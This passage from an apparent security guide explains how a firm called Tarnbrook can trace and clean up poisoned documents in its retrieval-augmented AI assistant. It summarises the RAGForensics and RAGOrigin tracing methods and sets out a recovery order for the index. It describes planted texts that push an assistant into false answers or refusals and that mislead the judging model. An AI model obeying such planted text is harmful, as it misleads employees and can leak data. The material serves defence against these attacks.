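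Storing a chunk's text and embedding in one database prevents a smaller mismatch. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, text and embeddings in separate databases were out of sync for an average of 3.54 milliseconds after a change, while a single database updated both at once. At Tarnbrook, using a single database would cut a few milliseconds from a delay of up to four hours.

### From a wrong answer to the text behind it

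An investigation usually starts when somebody recognises that an answer is wrong. To trace the answer, Tarnbrook needs a log entry for every prompt with the time, the user, the identifier and version of each chunk, and any tool calls or stored output. It needs the versions because an attacker may have since edited or deleted the document. The log should hold identifiers instead of full text where possible, so that it doesn't duplicate the contents of the HR folder. Old versions should be kept in a separate store that only investigators can open.

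When a prompt contains ten chunks, a person can often find the false one by reading them. Researchers have built programs to trace larger numbers of complaints. One is RAGForensics, introduced in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It retrieves the texts closest to the question, has a language model judge whether each one caused the wrong answer, removes those judged responsible, and repeats the search until enough harmless texts remain.

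The judging model can itself be misled by the text it reads. In a later comparison, RAGForensics missed 54 to 87 per cent of the planted texts in four attacks that made a system refuse to answer, apparently because instructions in those texts influenced the judge. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, designed RAGOrigin to rely less on such judgements:

1. It sorts texts by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of the size that the retriever normally returns.
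2. It has the model answer from each group in turn, until enough groups no longer produce the wrong answer.
3. It scores each text from these groups on its similarity to the question, its relevance in meaning, and how strongly it pushes a model towards the wrong answer.
4. It averages the three scores, splits the texts into two clusters and flags the cluster with the higher scores.

Across nine attacks and five collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1 per cent of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of harmless ones. Removing the flagged texts cut the attacks' success rates from 69–100 per cent to 1 per cent or less. Each trace took about two seconds. These attacks planted five texts per question, so the results may not hold for an attack that uses a single email.

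Both programs also need somebody to report the wrong answer. In the 2024 experiments on Copilot, Bob had no reason to report Eve's false sales figures once Alice's report no longer appeared in the answer. Models can also give wrong answers without any planted text, so investigators should read a flagged document before they accuse its writer. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) presents a tool that narrows the search to a span of characters within a chunk, which would help find one bad sentence in a long, otherwise correct wiki page.

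### Remove the text and rebuild the index

Suppose the bad document is a stranger's email. Tarnbrook's log shows it entered three prompts, and an employee saved one of the resulting summaries on the wiki. That summary then entered 40 more prompts, which led to two saved notes. The investigator traces each saved text through the log until she finds no more. This leaves four texts to remove and 43 prompts to check for leaked data or unwanted actions. The log doesn't show when an employee copied text by hand, so she should also search the index for passages similar to the false one.

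The recovery then follows this order:

1. Stop the affected connectors and any tools that can write or send.
2. Block the bad document in the connector and remove it from the index. If the investigator removes only the index entry, the next run will copy the document back.
3. Find its writer and check what else that account has added. A sender's address is weak evidence, since strangers can invent one.
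4. Quarantine everything derived from the document, and restore only what a person has checked.
5. If an intruder may have controlled a component, replace its credentials and reinstall it before rebuilding.
6. Rebuild the damaged parts from trusted originals, then repeat the permission tests and the question that exposed the problem.

Quarantine will remove some harmless notes, because a summary can draw on a bad document without repeating anything false. If the document is a widely read wiki page, this could affect hundreds of notes. Tarnbrook can restore the most useful ones first, but using them all unchecked would risk spreading the false text again.

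How much to rebuild depends on what the attacker controlled. If he only sent an email, deleting it and everything derived from it is enough, unless the assistant leaked a password or key, which would also need replacing. If he controlled the index writer, any entry or permission list could be false, and Tarnbrook should rebuild the whole index. With a large embedding model, that could take a laptop about half a day. Tarnbrook has to replace the credentials first, or the attacker could alter the new index too.

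The original documents may need repair too. If the intruder also had an employee's wiki login, Tarnbrook can restore the pages he changed to their last version before the break-in, but it will lose any legitimate edits made to them since. Investigators may want to keep the old index as evidence. They should store it offline and delete it when they have finished, because it still contains every document the company has removed.
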